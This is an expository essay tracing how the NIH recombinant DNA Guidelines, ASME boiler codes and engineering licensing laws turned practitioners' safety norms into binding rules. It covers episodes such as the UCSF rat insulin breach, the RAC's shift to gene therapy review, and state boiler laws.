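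Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had to follow the Guidelines although he disliked them and called the dangers imaginary. He had helped to write them as a member of the RAC. In 1977 an environmental group discovered that NIH had no memorandum of agreement on file for his experiments. NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated. It concluded that the document was missing because of a bureaucratic muddle and that his laboratory had followed the rules throughout. NIH was harsher in 1981 with Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

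Another Harvard group avoided the rules legally. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported that Walter Gilbert and his colleagues had gone to England to try to make bacteria produce human insulin, because the regulations there were less strict. The attempt failed when a scrap of rat DNA contaminated the human material. Their trip suggests that the American rules constrained them at home, but that researchers could escape the rules by going abroad.

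Companies that took no federal money didn't have to follow the NIH Guidelines, but most said they would. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the Guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes federal agencies as having compelled private laboratories to comply, which seems too strong. NIH added a section headed "Voluntary Compliance" to the Guidelines in 1980, and Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that no national law made them mandatory for industry.

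### The rat insulin breach

Several groups were racing to do the rat insulin experiment in early 1977. Boyer's laboratory at UCSF had built a new plasmid, pBR322, that made gene splicing much easier. In mid-January the RAC approved it provisionally but wanted more safety data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague there told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich didn't realise that approval differed from certification, and he went ahead.

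He and his colleagues learned on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid. They made no new recombinant bacteria after that, but kept growing and examining the ones they had until early March. In mid-March William Rutter, the head of the department, telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of NIH who also chaired the RAC. They agreed that the team would destroy the bacteria and that Rutter would not make a formal report. Ullrich destroyed them on 19 March and repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified in April. UCSF announced the insulin gene at a press conference in May and did not mention the breach.

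NIH's recombinant DNA office found out in September, when a reporter from *Science* called to ask about it. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake. In 1995 a federal judge hearing a patent dispute between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly rejected much of that account, finding that the team had knowingly kept using the plasmid, had saved the purified DNA when it destroyed the bacteria, and had published results from the forbidden experiment as if they came from the permitted one. The university was appealing when Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997.

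The Senate held hearings in November 1977, but UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action. Nobody had been in danger. Later tests showed that pBR322 was safer than the plasmid the team had switched to, and NIH certified it in July. Still, the episode reflects badly on enforcement, because NIH relied on researchers to report themselves, and these researchers risked losing a scientific race and possible commercial deals if they did. UCSF's own biosafety committee first heard of the breach as a rumour from a technician, and then got an incomplete account. The Guidelines were weak on checkable compliance, because an outsider who could easily inspect a laboratory's airlocks would still struggle to tell which plasmid was in a tube.

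### Cambridge and Congress

Local governments could impose rules on people outside NIH's authority. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied the matter. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the seven knew anything about recombinant DNA when the city appointed them. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted their report in February.

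The Cambridge ordinance added containment requirements and health monitoring. Five other towns, including Princeton and Berkeley, also made the Guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland. These laws worked much like adoption by reference, but the standard came from a public funder rather than a private body. The seven members of the Cambridge board had no stake in the research, yet after months of argument they chose nearly the same rules as the biologists. This doesn't prove that the rules were right, since the board relied heavily on expert witnesses, but it makes the Guidelines harder to dismiss as purely self-serving.

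In Congress, Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the first bill in February 1977. Fredrickson counts 12 bills in the Congress of 1977–78, and Talbot counts 16 in 1977 alone. Some sponsors wanted to license researchers and laboratories, and others wanted to stop all the research until someone had assessed the risk. The original purpose had been only to extend the Guidelines to private industry, which a committee of federal agencies had concluded would require a statute. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill based on the committee's sketch of one in April 1977, then rewrote the bill radically. His bill and a House bill introduced in 1978 both got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

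The sponsors disagreed about penalties and about whether a federal law should stop towns from setting stricter rules. Scientists, led by the microbiologist Harlyn Halvorson, also lobbied hard. Meanwhile, the case for a law weakened. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ, and the first copied mammalian genes gave legislators some benefits to consider. Cook-Deegan thinks the outcome might have been different if the UCSF breach had become public that spring, when the bills had the most momentum, so the failure of the system's own reporting rules may have helped it survive.

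### Foresight or the threat of a law?

Some participants credit the success to the scientists' foresight and sense of duty, while others stress that Congress was ready to impose something worse. Most of the accounts come from people who built or ran the system, including Fredrickson and Talbot, and they had reason to think well of it. Cook-Deegan's account is the least flattering, partly because he could draw on evidence from the patent trial.

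Foresight explains the pause better than fear of regulation does. The scientists at the Gordon Conference wrote their letter nearly four years before the first bill, and Berg's committee had no regulator to appease. By Asilomar, motives were more mixed. Some participants thought governments would ban the research unless scientists showed that they took the hazards seriously, and the lawyers' warnings made agreement seem urgent.

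But foresight did not keep scientists compliant for long. By the spring of 1976, Fredrickson writes, the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", and Stetten warned him that researchers waiting for the Guidelines were close to mutiny. These researchers had observed the pause without a known violation, but the rules they had agreed to wait for were late, and their competitors were moving ahead. Without the Guidelines, the norm would probably have begun to fade within two years of the Berg letter.

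The threat of legislation mattered most in 1977. That February Fredrickson invited leading scientists, many of whom had been indifferent until then, to NIH to read passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties. According to Cook-Deegan, Fredrickson thought that scientists who disliked the RAC should try what Congress had in mind. The threat helped turn people who resented the Guidelines into defenders, but it was much less effective at making any one laboratory comply. Ullrich and his colleagues were examining their forbidden bacteria in the same month that Bumpers introduced his bill. If the threat affected the people who knew about the breach, it gave them a reason to keep quiet.

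Federal funding gave individual laboratories a reason to comply. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, lists it first among the reasons the arrangement worked, because researchers knew they could lose their grants for a violation. Thomas thought the dangers were imaginary but still obeyed, which neither foresight nor fear of Congress can explain. The threat of legislation helped protect the funding agency's role, but the agency's control over grants did most to make the rules binding.

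Companies offer a partial check on this, since they faced the threat of a law but didn't depend on NIH grants. If they had complied only because of that threat, they should have dropped the Guidelines once the bills failed in 1978. But Johnson described most of them as still complying voluntarily in 1982. This evidence is weak, because nobody was inspecting the companies and they had other reasons to comply, including local ordinances, the need for drug approvals and another Senate bill in 1980, which also failed.

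## What happened to the recombinant DNA rules over the next fifty years?

By 1982, when Johnson found most companies still complying, the rules had become much easier to follow. The scientists at Asilomar had expected this, and wanted precautions to start strict and ease as people learned more about the risks. But the 1976 Guidelines had no revision procedure, and LeRoy Walters, in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, thinks this may have mattered more than their strictness. Without such a procedure, a proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to break them.

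### The loosening

The first major revision took effect in January 1979. NIH lowered the containment levels for many experiments and, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of European biologists' part in the affair, also suggested shifting the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. Even so, Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, worried that NIH was moving too slowly and that the RAC was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

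The biggest changes concerned *E. coli* K-12, which researchers used in about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Early in 1980 NIH stopped asking many of these researchers for details of their experiments. They only had to notify their university's biosafety committee. That November NIH lowered the physical containment requirements. In 1981 representatives of the local committees wrote to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which responded by voting to exempt research with K-12 and a few other hosts. The exemption covered most of the field, though some K-12 experiments, such as those with genes for potent toxins, stayed under the rules.

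In 1980 and 1981, some of the Asilomar organisers and others proposed abolishing the RAC and turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code. This would have reversed the move to binding rules that the organisers had asked for seven years earlier. Fredrickson and the RAC's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, preferred to keep the committee and the rules but relax the rules further, partly to reassure the public and policymakers.

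### Evidence or convenience?

Most of the people who called for looser rules stood to benefit from them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the risk was small. What they knew when NIH acted matters more. NIH already had the reassuring conclusion about E. coli K-12 from the 1977 Falmouth meeting. In January 1978, virologists met at Ascot, England, to discuss experiments with viral DNA, and NIH adopted their recommendations with few changes.

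These were expert opinions, but NIH also ran a direct test. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus. The experiment could easily have gone the other way, so it was better evidence than another meeting of experts would have been. However, it covered only one virus, and the results appeared in March 1979, after the first revision but before the larger changes of 1980 and 1981. Strict rules can also delay the evidence that would justify relaxing them. Fredrickson complains that the containment rules hampered efforts to measure the risk.

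The evidence also persuaded some people who had little to gain from looser rules. In late 1978, after some prodding from Califano, Fredrickson enlarged the RAC to include members with a wider range of views, and this committee presided over the fastest relaxation of the rules. Its lay members still depended on scientists for technical advice.

Other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time, but this was only partly independent confirmation of the American decision. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes coordinated efforts by NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization, an association of leading biologists, to relax the American rules. Governments also had reason to fear losing research to more permissive countries, as the Harvard group's trip to England had shown.

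Commercial pressure was certainly growing. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism, and Congress made it easier for universities to patent federally funded work. Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent the RAC their plans for large-scale production, and the committee had to decide whether to meet in private to protect their secrets. Fredrickson was later pleased that the RAC had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. Commercial pressure probably affected the pace of changes to the rules, especially after 1980. It explains their direction less well because, although Genentech had existed since 1976, most of this activity came after the Falmouth and Ascot meetings.

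On balance, the relaxation was mostly based on evidence. The best support for that judgement is that after 1981 most K-12 research went ahead without the rules, and the feared epidemics still did not happen. NIH also kept some restrictions. For example, it must still approve experiments that would give a microbe resistance to an important drug, if the microbe doesn't acquire that resistance naturally. This was one of the dangers in the Berg letter of 1974.

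Walters, who served on the RAC, roughly estimates that Asilomar and the committee set research back by two or three years at most. But Fredrickson, who like Walters had reason to defend the system, writes that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments. If Walters is about right, the delay was small and worth accepting when nobody could estimate the danger. It would have been shorter if NIH had been able to revise the rules in 1977.

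### The RAC finds a new job

By 1982 the RAC had little laboratory work left to oversee. That November a presidential bioethics commission published *Splicing Life*, a report on the genetic engineering of human beings, and suggested a revised RAC as one way to oversee such engineering. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the RAC agreed in April 1983 to help NIH respond to the report. A working group then recommended that the RAC oversee the first attempts at gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells.

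Researchers would submit each planned trial, or protocol, to a subcommittee, and the full RAC would then consider the subcommittee's recommendation. In 1984 and 1985, another working group, under Walters, wrote a guide for judging the protocols. The RAC reviewed its first protocol in 1989, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. In 1990, Michael Blaese, French Anderson and their colleagues at NIH carried out the first authorised gene therapy experiment.

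Gene therapy trials also needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has legal authority over experimental treatments. The FDA reviewed them in private, while the RAC's reviews were public. As the FDA gained its own experts in the early 1990s, the two reviews increasingly overlapped, and in 1995 the agencies agreed to decide jointly which protocols the RAC should review.

In July 1996 Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, proposed abolishing the RAC and leaving all approval of gene therapy trials to the FDA. The American Society for Microbiology was among those who objected. NIH published a revised plan that November. In its final decision, in October 1997, it kept the committee, which could still discuss protocols in public, but gave up its own power to approve trials.

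Patients kept some protection because the FDA could still stop a trial, including one by a company that took no federal money. In that respect the rules had become more binding, since they now rested on a regulator's legal powers instead of a condition of funding. But the FDA did not take over the public discussion.

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a rare inherited liver disorder that makes ammonia build up in the blood, but he was relatively healthy. His death brought closer scrutiny of gene therapy, and Fredrickson expected stricter rules on researchers' financial interests in their own trials. NIH had lost its veto two years earlier, but the RAC had approved this trial in 1995, when NIH still had that power. Case-by-case review by a public committee had not prevented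 the death, although stronger supervision after the trial began might have changed how the researchers ran it.

After another decade of research, NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, whether the RAC still needed to review individual protocols. In 2014 the institute recommended that the RAC review only exceptional ones. From 2016 NIH let the local committees that oversee biosafety and human subjects decide which protocols might qualify for RAC review. Very few reached the RAC, and in August 2018 NIH cited the low number as a reason to end the reviews.

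This reason was partly circular, because NIH had designed the rules to keep the number low. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that RAC members might have chosen more protocols if they had been allowed to. Others argued that gene editing raised new questions and that no other body held such discussions in public. NIH (2019) replied in its final notice that there was not enough evidence to justify treating gene therapy differently from other clinical research. As in 1978, those who wanted special precautions had to prove the need for them.

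NIH ended the reviews in April 2019, renamed the committee, and broadened its task to advising on emerging biotechnologies. It also stopped updating its database of gene therapy trials. NIH had good reason to end the duplication, since the FDA had begun to license gene therapies and already received the same protocols and safety reports. The loss of openness was harder to justify, and the FDA's reviews did not make up for it.

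### How well do the local committees work?

The institutional biosafety committees have outlasted both the RAC's detailed code and its protocol reviews. Each must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that most committees also oversee hazardous work that NIH doesn't require them to review, such as storing deadly pathogens. This extra work suggests that institutions find the committees useful.

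There is much less evidence on whether the committees make laboratories safer. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, describe four decades under the Guidelines as successful self-regulation. But most recombinant DNA research turned out to be safe, so weak and strong committees could have similar safety records. Better measures would be how committees handle the minority of experiments that are dangerous, or how many accidents they prevent, but nobody has collected nationwide data on either.

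The committees have also been hard to inspect. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked for their minutes and concluded that the system was failing. More recently, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet critical of risky virus research, reported that getting an up-to-date picture meant requesting records from hundreds of institutions, some of which stonewalled. NIH now requires institutions to post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025. This should make it much easier to compare committees, although the minutes don't show what researchers did after the meetings.

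Some biosafety committee reviews add little. Enama, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Update on policy change proposal to end Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) review*, counted more than 100 local reviews in ten years of HIV vaccines developed at one NIH centre. NIH also still required reviews of another vaccine that researchers had given to people for more than 20 years. The authors had an interest in fewer reviews because they worked at NIH, which was running such trials, but a hundredth review still seems unlikely to add much.

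In other cases, committees may know too little. When NIH proposed to end RAC review, a few commenters said that local committees lacked the expertise to judge gene therapy trials and relied on the RAC's discussions. NIH replied that the committees had always had this responsibility and could bring in outside experts, but this doesn't show that small committees can find or afford them.

Biosafety officers, who manage laboratory safety for their institutions, have similar worries. In a survey by their professional association, ABSA International (2026), one respondent said that institutions interpret laboratory safety in wildly different ways. Another feared that administrators without laboratory experience would rubber-stamp approvals. Several wanted the committees to have the same standing as those that oversee animal experiments and human subjects. These individual complaints can't show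 how common the problems are, but they come from people who help run the system, who rarely have much to gain from calling it weak.

### The proposal to replace the Guidelines

NIH announced in September 2025 that it would modernise its biosafety rules. It held six regional meetings and received more than 200 comments. On 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. The comment period closed on 19 October. By early December NIH had not issued a final policy, so the Guidelines, amended many times since 1976, were still in force.

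Since 1976 the rules have depended mainly on technique. A researcher may need a committee's approval to splice a gene into a harmless bacterium but not to grow a natural pathogen. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would instead apply the rules to work that poses a known or potential risk to human health. The draft covers natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, and toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can spread and damage the brain). A separate federal policy covers research that makes viruses more dangerous. The draft drops the idea that gene splicing needs its own rules, an idea many biologists had abandoned by 1980.

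The draft would apply to all such biomedical laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. NIH already uses this method for recombinant DNA, but the draft would extend it to many more experiments. Before any of them could go ahead, an authorised official would have to give NIH a written assurance that the institution complied. NIH would have to approve the assurance and could later restrict or withdraw its approval. The assurance resembles the memorandum of agreement that was missing from Charles Thomas's file in 1977, except that it would last up to four years and cover the whole institution.

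An institution that broke the rules could face extra conditions on its grants or lose them, and NIH could consider the violation in future funding decisions. Institutions would have to tell NIH about serious incidents within 24 hours of learning of them and send a full report within 30 days. Serious incidents would include suspected laboratory infections, leaks that could endanger the community, and work done without a committee's approval. Institutions would also have to publish every incident report, including those on minor incidents that didn't need to go to NIH.

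Publishing reports may discourage people from making them, as the secrecy around the rat insulin breach suggests. NIH has proposed a national centre for biosafety data to reduce this problem, where institutions could report near misses confidentially. NIH would not use those reports to punish anyone unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. The centre could also begin to supply the missing evidence on how often things go wrong.

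A single committee member or a small group could approve low-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the current Guidelines do not allow (NIH, 2026). This would cover research with many common pathogens in their natural form, well-characterised cell lines, and modified versions of harmless microbes. Local committees could also lower the containment level for moderately dangerous microbes without asking NIH. For the most dangerous microbes, NIH would have to approve the first such request, and other committees could then follow its decision.

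The draft is lighter only in some respects. It would require approval for modified forms of certain harmless microbes, including K-12, although NIH exempted most K-12 research in 1981. Routine cloning may not need approval, because the requirement applies only when there is a risk to human health, but the wording leaves room for doubt. But the draft's list of work that needs NIH's approval doesn't include experiments that transfer drug resistance, so a local committee could apparently approve them alone.

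Biosafety professionals had pressed NIH on many of these points before the draft appeared. ABSA International supported a wider scope and lighter review of low-risk work, so the disagreement was mostly about burden and resources. ABSA asked for realistic deadlines and funding, and warned that reporting trivial exposures to NIH might have no benefit. Campus safety staff told NIH at a meeting that small institutions already struggled to staff their committees and would find a wider scope harder to manage than large institutions would (NIH, 2026). Some participants wanted a share of grant money to pay for biosafety.

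NIH accepted some of this advice. Under its draft, local committees would handle minor incidents themselves, much as members of the University of Maryland, Baltimore committee had suggested when they asked NIH (2026) for a reporting threshold. NIH has also promised templates and guidance. But the draft provides no dedicated money for the extra work, and institutions would have only six months to prepare after the final policy appeared. A small college might respond by giving up hazardous research or by approving more of it with less scrutiny.

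ABSA International also wanted a single approach to biological risk for all research, regardless of who funds it. NIH can't provide that through grant conditions, and the draft only encourages companies without NIH money to follow the same principles.

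## How did engineers' codes become law, and which parts did not?

NIH's rules bind institutions that take its money. American engineers' rules for steam boilers apply more widely, because states have made them law for most people who build or own a boiler. Engineers have also tried to govern themselves through licensing and codes of ethics. Licensing became law too, but most engineers who work for companies are exempt, and codes of ethics have had little force against an employer.

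### Insurers wrote the first rules

A steam boiler heats water under pressure in a closed vessel. If the shell splits, much of the water turns to steam almost at once, and the force can throw the boiler half a mile. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reported 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. The figures came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, the first American firm to insure boilers.

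The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes modest aims, such as exchanging technical information and socialising, though legend has it that the founders met to deal with unsafe boilers. The society's first boiler code, in 1884, covered how to test boilers but not how to build them safely. Meanwhile, boilers were becoming larger and more powerful. The typical working pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, when the country had about 100,000 boilers. More than 2,000 exploded in ASME's first decade, or roughly one in 500 each year.

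Insurers had a stronger reason to act, because they paid for the damage. Hartford developed construction standards in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. Hartford also inspected the boilers it insured. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from about 1916, Fitch estimated that inspection cost boiler insurers about half of their premium income. Inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects in the ten years to 1915, about 184,000 of them dangerous, according to figures Fitch took from Hartford's magazine.

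Private inspection of this kind could work better than a government standard. Fressoz, in *Political economy of safety standards*, compares nineteenth-century France, where the state set rules for boilers, with Britain, where the state left them to industry. British insurers controlled the risk effectively and had far more resources than the French officials who supervised the rules.

But an owner who didn't want an inspector could go without insurance. Fitch noted that most railway locomotives were uninsured and that their boilers had an exceptionally bad record.

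### A factory explosion and two state laws

On 20 March 1905, the chief engineer of the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, started an old reserve boiler he did not trust. It exploded and tore through the four-storey wooden building. The roof and floors collapsed on the workers, gas from broken pipes fed a fire, and 58 people died.

Another boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Lynn in 1906, and the governor of Massachusetts demanded action in his inaugural address, according to ASME. In 1907 the state created a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published a brief set of rules in 1908. The rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch, for example, and set requirements for rivets and safety plugs.

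One of ASME's histories says the society set up this board. Another, *140 Years and Counting*, says the state did, as does the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of the officials who enforce boiler laws. If the state did set it up, Massachusetts had legally binding construction rules before ASME had written any. The practitioners' norm that came before the law was the one the insurers and manufacturers had agreed on in 1889.

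Ohio passed a boiler law in 1911. Steam engineers there had wanted compulsory inspection for years, but opponents had blocked two bills in the previous session. Then in May 1910 three boilers exploded at a tin plate works in Canton and killed at least 15 people. Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, also reports a claim that sellers were disguising boilers banned in other states with paint and tar and dumping them in Ohio. If so, each state that passed a law made its neighbours more dangerous and gave them another reason to pass one.

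Ohio's legislators left the technical details to a board, which soon banned lap seams on steam traction engines. In a lap seam, the edges of two plates overlap, and cracks can grow where an inspector can't see them.

### Why manufacturers wanted one code

As more states passed laws, manufacturers had to satisfy more sets of rules. C. E. Gorton, who campaigned for uniform laws, recalled seeing a boiler with 22 stamps for different state standards.

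In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a single code. According to ASME, he was also president of a boiler company and an active member of the manufacturers' association. John Stevens, who chaired the code committee, had served on the Massachusetts board. Brennan lists the other members as an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer, two boiler manufacturers and a mechanical engineer. Nobody on the list represented the factories that bought boilers or the workers who tended them.

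A code could benefit careful manufacturers by letting them sell the same design in every state and by holding competitors who built cheaper, weaker boilers to the same standard. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, these manufacturers were mostly asking for something that would help their business. This doesn't make the code a bad one, but it helps explain why the industry put so much effort into it.

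Other manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure, and some railway managers wanted different inspection requirements from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest what he saw as propaganda for state control of boiler design. He also accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. His suspicion had some basis, since his competitors were helping to decide how he could build boilers. Decades later, ASME lost an antitrust case over a similar complaint from a company called Hydrolevel.

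ASME published the first edition, dated 1914, in 1915. It had 114 small pages.

By then Americans had known for decades that boilers exploded. In 1865, fifty years before the code appeared, the boilers of the steamship *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,500 people. A visible hazard was evidently not enough to produce national rules for building boilers. The bigger change came between 1905 and 1911, when two industrial states showed that they would write rules themselves. The boiler code is therefore stronger evidence than the biologists' pause that a backstop matters, although the engineers were responding to actual laws and not just the threat of them.

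### How the code binds an owner

ASME can't force anyone to follow its code. States do that, and South Carolina's Boiler Safety Act of 2005, which the National Board reprinted in its magazine, is a good example of how. A hospital that installs a new high-pressure steam boiler there depends on a chain of private and public bodies:

1. Volunteers on ASME's committees write and revise the code. ASME had more than 800 of them in the early 2000s, including metallurgists and chemists as well as mechanical engineers.
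2. The Act requires a new boiler to follow ASME's code or another nationally recognised construction code.
3. The manufacturer marks the boiler to show which code it meets and registers it with the National Board, whose system requires an inspection by a third party.
4. An inspector examines the boiler every year, on the inside if possible. Inspectors must pass an examination that meets the National Board's requirements, or already hold an equivalent qualification. They work for the company that insures or operates the boiler, because the Act doesn't allow the state to pay them.
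5. The hospital sends the state the inspector's report, or an insurance certificate confirming that the boiler passed.
6. If something is wrong, the state can order repairs, stop the hospital from using the boiler, and fine it up to $5,000 for each violation.

Compliance with boiler rules is much easier to check than it was for recombinant DNA, because an official can read the stamp on a boiler and look up its registration. The least reliable check is probably an inspection by someone who works for the boiler's operator. The operator might prefer to save the cost of a repair, whereas an insurer that employs an inspector loses money if the boiler explodes.

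States differ in how they adopt the code. Wisconsin has adopted it by reference since 1956, one edition at a time. *Boilers and Pressure Vessels*, a Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services rule from about 2011, describes how officials review the new edition, consult a council that includes manufacturers, insurers and labour, and get the attorney general's consent. The state's own rules take priority where they differ from the code. Adopting editions one at a time causes delays. ASME had issued a 2010 edition by the time of the rule, but neighbouring Illinois, Iowa and Michigan were still using the 2007 edition, in some cases with later additions.

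South Carolina's Act instead accepts any boiler that meets the most recent edition of the code. A committee of volunteers can therefore change what the state accepts without a vote by any state official. This helps the law keep up with the technology, which the NIH Guidelines failed to do in 1977, but the state's voters can't remove the committee if they dislike its decisions. A Maine bill, *LD 0719*, would have taken a middle course by having a state board follow the code and its amendments "as nearly as practicable", after a public hearing.

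### One inspector and one stamp

Even with a common code, a state could refuse to trust an inspector from elsewhere. In December 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board to solve this problem. According to the National Board, Myers described it in 1921 as the enforcement body of ASME's committee, with the aims of "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". The board began to issue commissions, qualifications that inspectors can use in more than one state. ASME also let the board appoint a member of the code committee, so that people who enforced the code had a say in writing it.

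Brennan reports that by 1924 the National Board had authorised 75 manufacturers to register boilers and commissioned 338 inspectors. By 2019 manufacturers were registering 1.8 million boilers, pressure vessels and other items a year, an estimated 90 per cent of the equipment made in North America.

The laws also came to cover more boilers. In 1917 California exempted railway and farm boilers, but the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Century Jurisdiction* lists neither among the exemptions for 1925. Ohio extended inspection to several kinds of boiler it had left out in 1911.

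South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler safety law. Its legislators introduced 20 bills over 30 years, and businesses that used boilers and pressure vessels opposed them. Senate rules let a single member hold up a bill. The bill that passed in 2005 exempted all pressure vessels, such as compressed-air tanks, because their owners had objected most. While it was before the legislature, a boiler exploded in the state capital and killed its operator, Tommy Jarvis. His family lobbied for the bill, and the governor let it become law without signing it. According to the Wisconsin department, every state had adopted at least part of ASME's code by about 2011, almost a century after the first edition.

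### Did boilers become safer?

Far fewer people now die in boiler accidents. The table compares Hartford's figures for 1880 with annual averages from ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*.

| Place and period | Deaths a year | Injuries a year | What the count covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 1880 | 259 | 555 | Boiler explosions |
| North America, 1992–2001 | About 13 | About 72 | Boiler and pressure vessel accidents |

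Deaths fell to about a twentieth of the 1880 count, even though the later count covers more equipment and roughly six times as many people. The 1880 count was probably too low, since *Steam*, a book from the period, assumed that many explosions went unrecorded.

Some accounts exaggerate the original problem. The Wisconsin department states that boiler accidents were killing more than 50,000 people a year when ASME set up its committee. Farm Collector puts the rate just before 1911 at about one explosion a day. To reach that total, each explosion would have had to kill more than 130 people on average, but the Grover disaster, one of the worst in American history, killed 58.

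Two counts more than a century apart can't show how much of the improvement was due to the code. Fitch expected electricity to replace much of the steam power in factories, and thought workers' compensation laws were already making employers more careful. Brennan's timeline for the 1930s includes welded boiler drums, X-ray examination of welds, and reliable flame controls. The code came to cover welded drums too, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the rules from that of the technology.

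National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) identifies low water, operator error and poor maintenance as the leading causes of accidents over the previous five years. Bad construction is not on the list. ASME's first code may be part of the reason, since it dealt mainly with how manufacturers built boilers, but better steel could also have had this effect without any code.

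The evidence that inspection changed what owners did is stronger for railway locomotives, which federal inspectors began checking in 1912 under separate rules. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, concludes that the inspectors sharply reduced the number of defects through the 1920s, partly by persuading railways that the rules were good for them. The gains seem to have been expensive, though, and progress stalled after 1932.

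South Carolina went a long time without a law, so nobody there had to report accidents, and the National Board found that the state had few statistics. With better records, it might have provided a useful comparison.

### Licensing the engineer

Unlike the boiler code, which applies to a product whoever designed it, a licence applies to a person and in principle covers everything that person designs. Wyoming passed the first American law to license engineers in 1907. Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, traces it to the state engineer, Clarence Johnson, who was receiving many permit applications from people with no engineering background. He reported that the maps and plans changed after the law passed. Johnson was a public official, so this was not purely a practitioners' norm, but he was also an engineer trying to raise the standard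 of engineering work.

Disasters hastened the process in two states. California began to regulate civil engineers after the St. Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed an estimated 400 people. In Texas, a gas leak caused an explosion that killed nearly 300 students and teachers at a school in New London in March 1937. SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an archival record, reports that many people thought poor engineering was partly to blame. *The Texas Engineering License* (2013) notes that they also worried that the public couldn't tell who was qualified to practise. The governor signed an emergency licensing law on 28 May, about ten weeks after the explosion. Forty states already had such laws.

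Texas also responded to the explosion much more directly, with a law requiring gas companies to add a strong-smelling chemical to natural gas so that people would notice leaks. The licensing law provided only a limited test of engineers' competence. Until 1992, Texas judged applicants on their education and experience and didn't require an examination, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors.

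Texas's licensing law at first covered engineers in private industry as well as those who served the public directly. In 1965 the legislature exempted employees of private companies, mainly because industry considered the requirement too restrictive. It also made it easier to get a court order against people who practised without a licence, so the state could enforce the law more effectively but against fewer people. Most states have some version of the industrial exemption.

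The Texas exemption looks like erosion. The rule was loosened because companies found it burdensome, and the board's history mentions no evidence that their engineers' work had become less dangerous. Still, there is a reasonable case for the exemption. Two Rice University professors argued in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (Communications of the ACM) that corporations have the resources to tell professionals from charlatans, whereas civil engineers often work directly for governments and the public. Companies are also usually liable for what they sell. But a company's judgement of its engineers mainly protects the company. Someone injured by a badly designed machine had no part in choosing the engineer and may never learn who it was.

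Most engineers in industry can therefore work legally without a licence, and the Rice professors observed that few outside civil engineering try to get one. Civil engineers have a practical reason to get licensed, because officials usually won't approve plans for a bridge or a large building without a licensed engineer's seal, whereas drawings for a product such as a washing machine don't need one.

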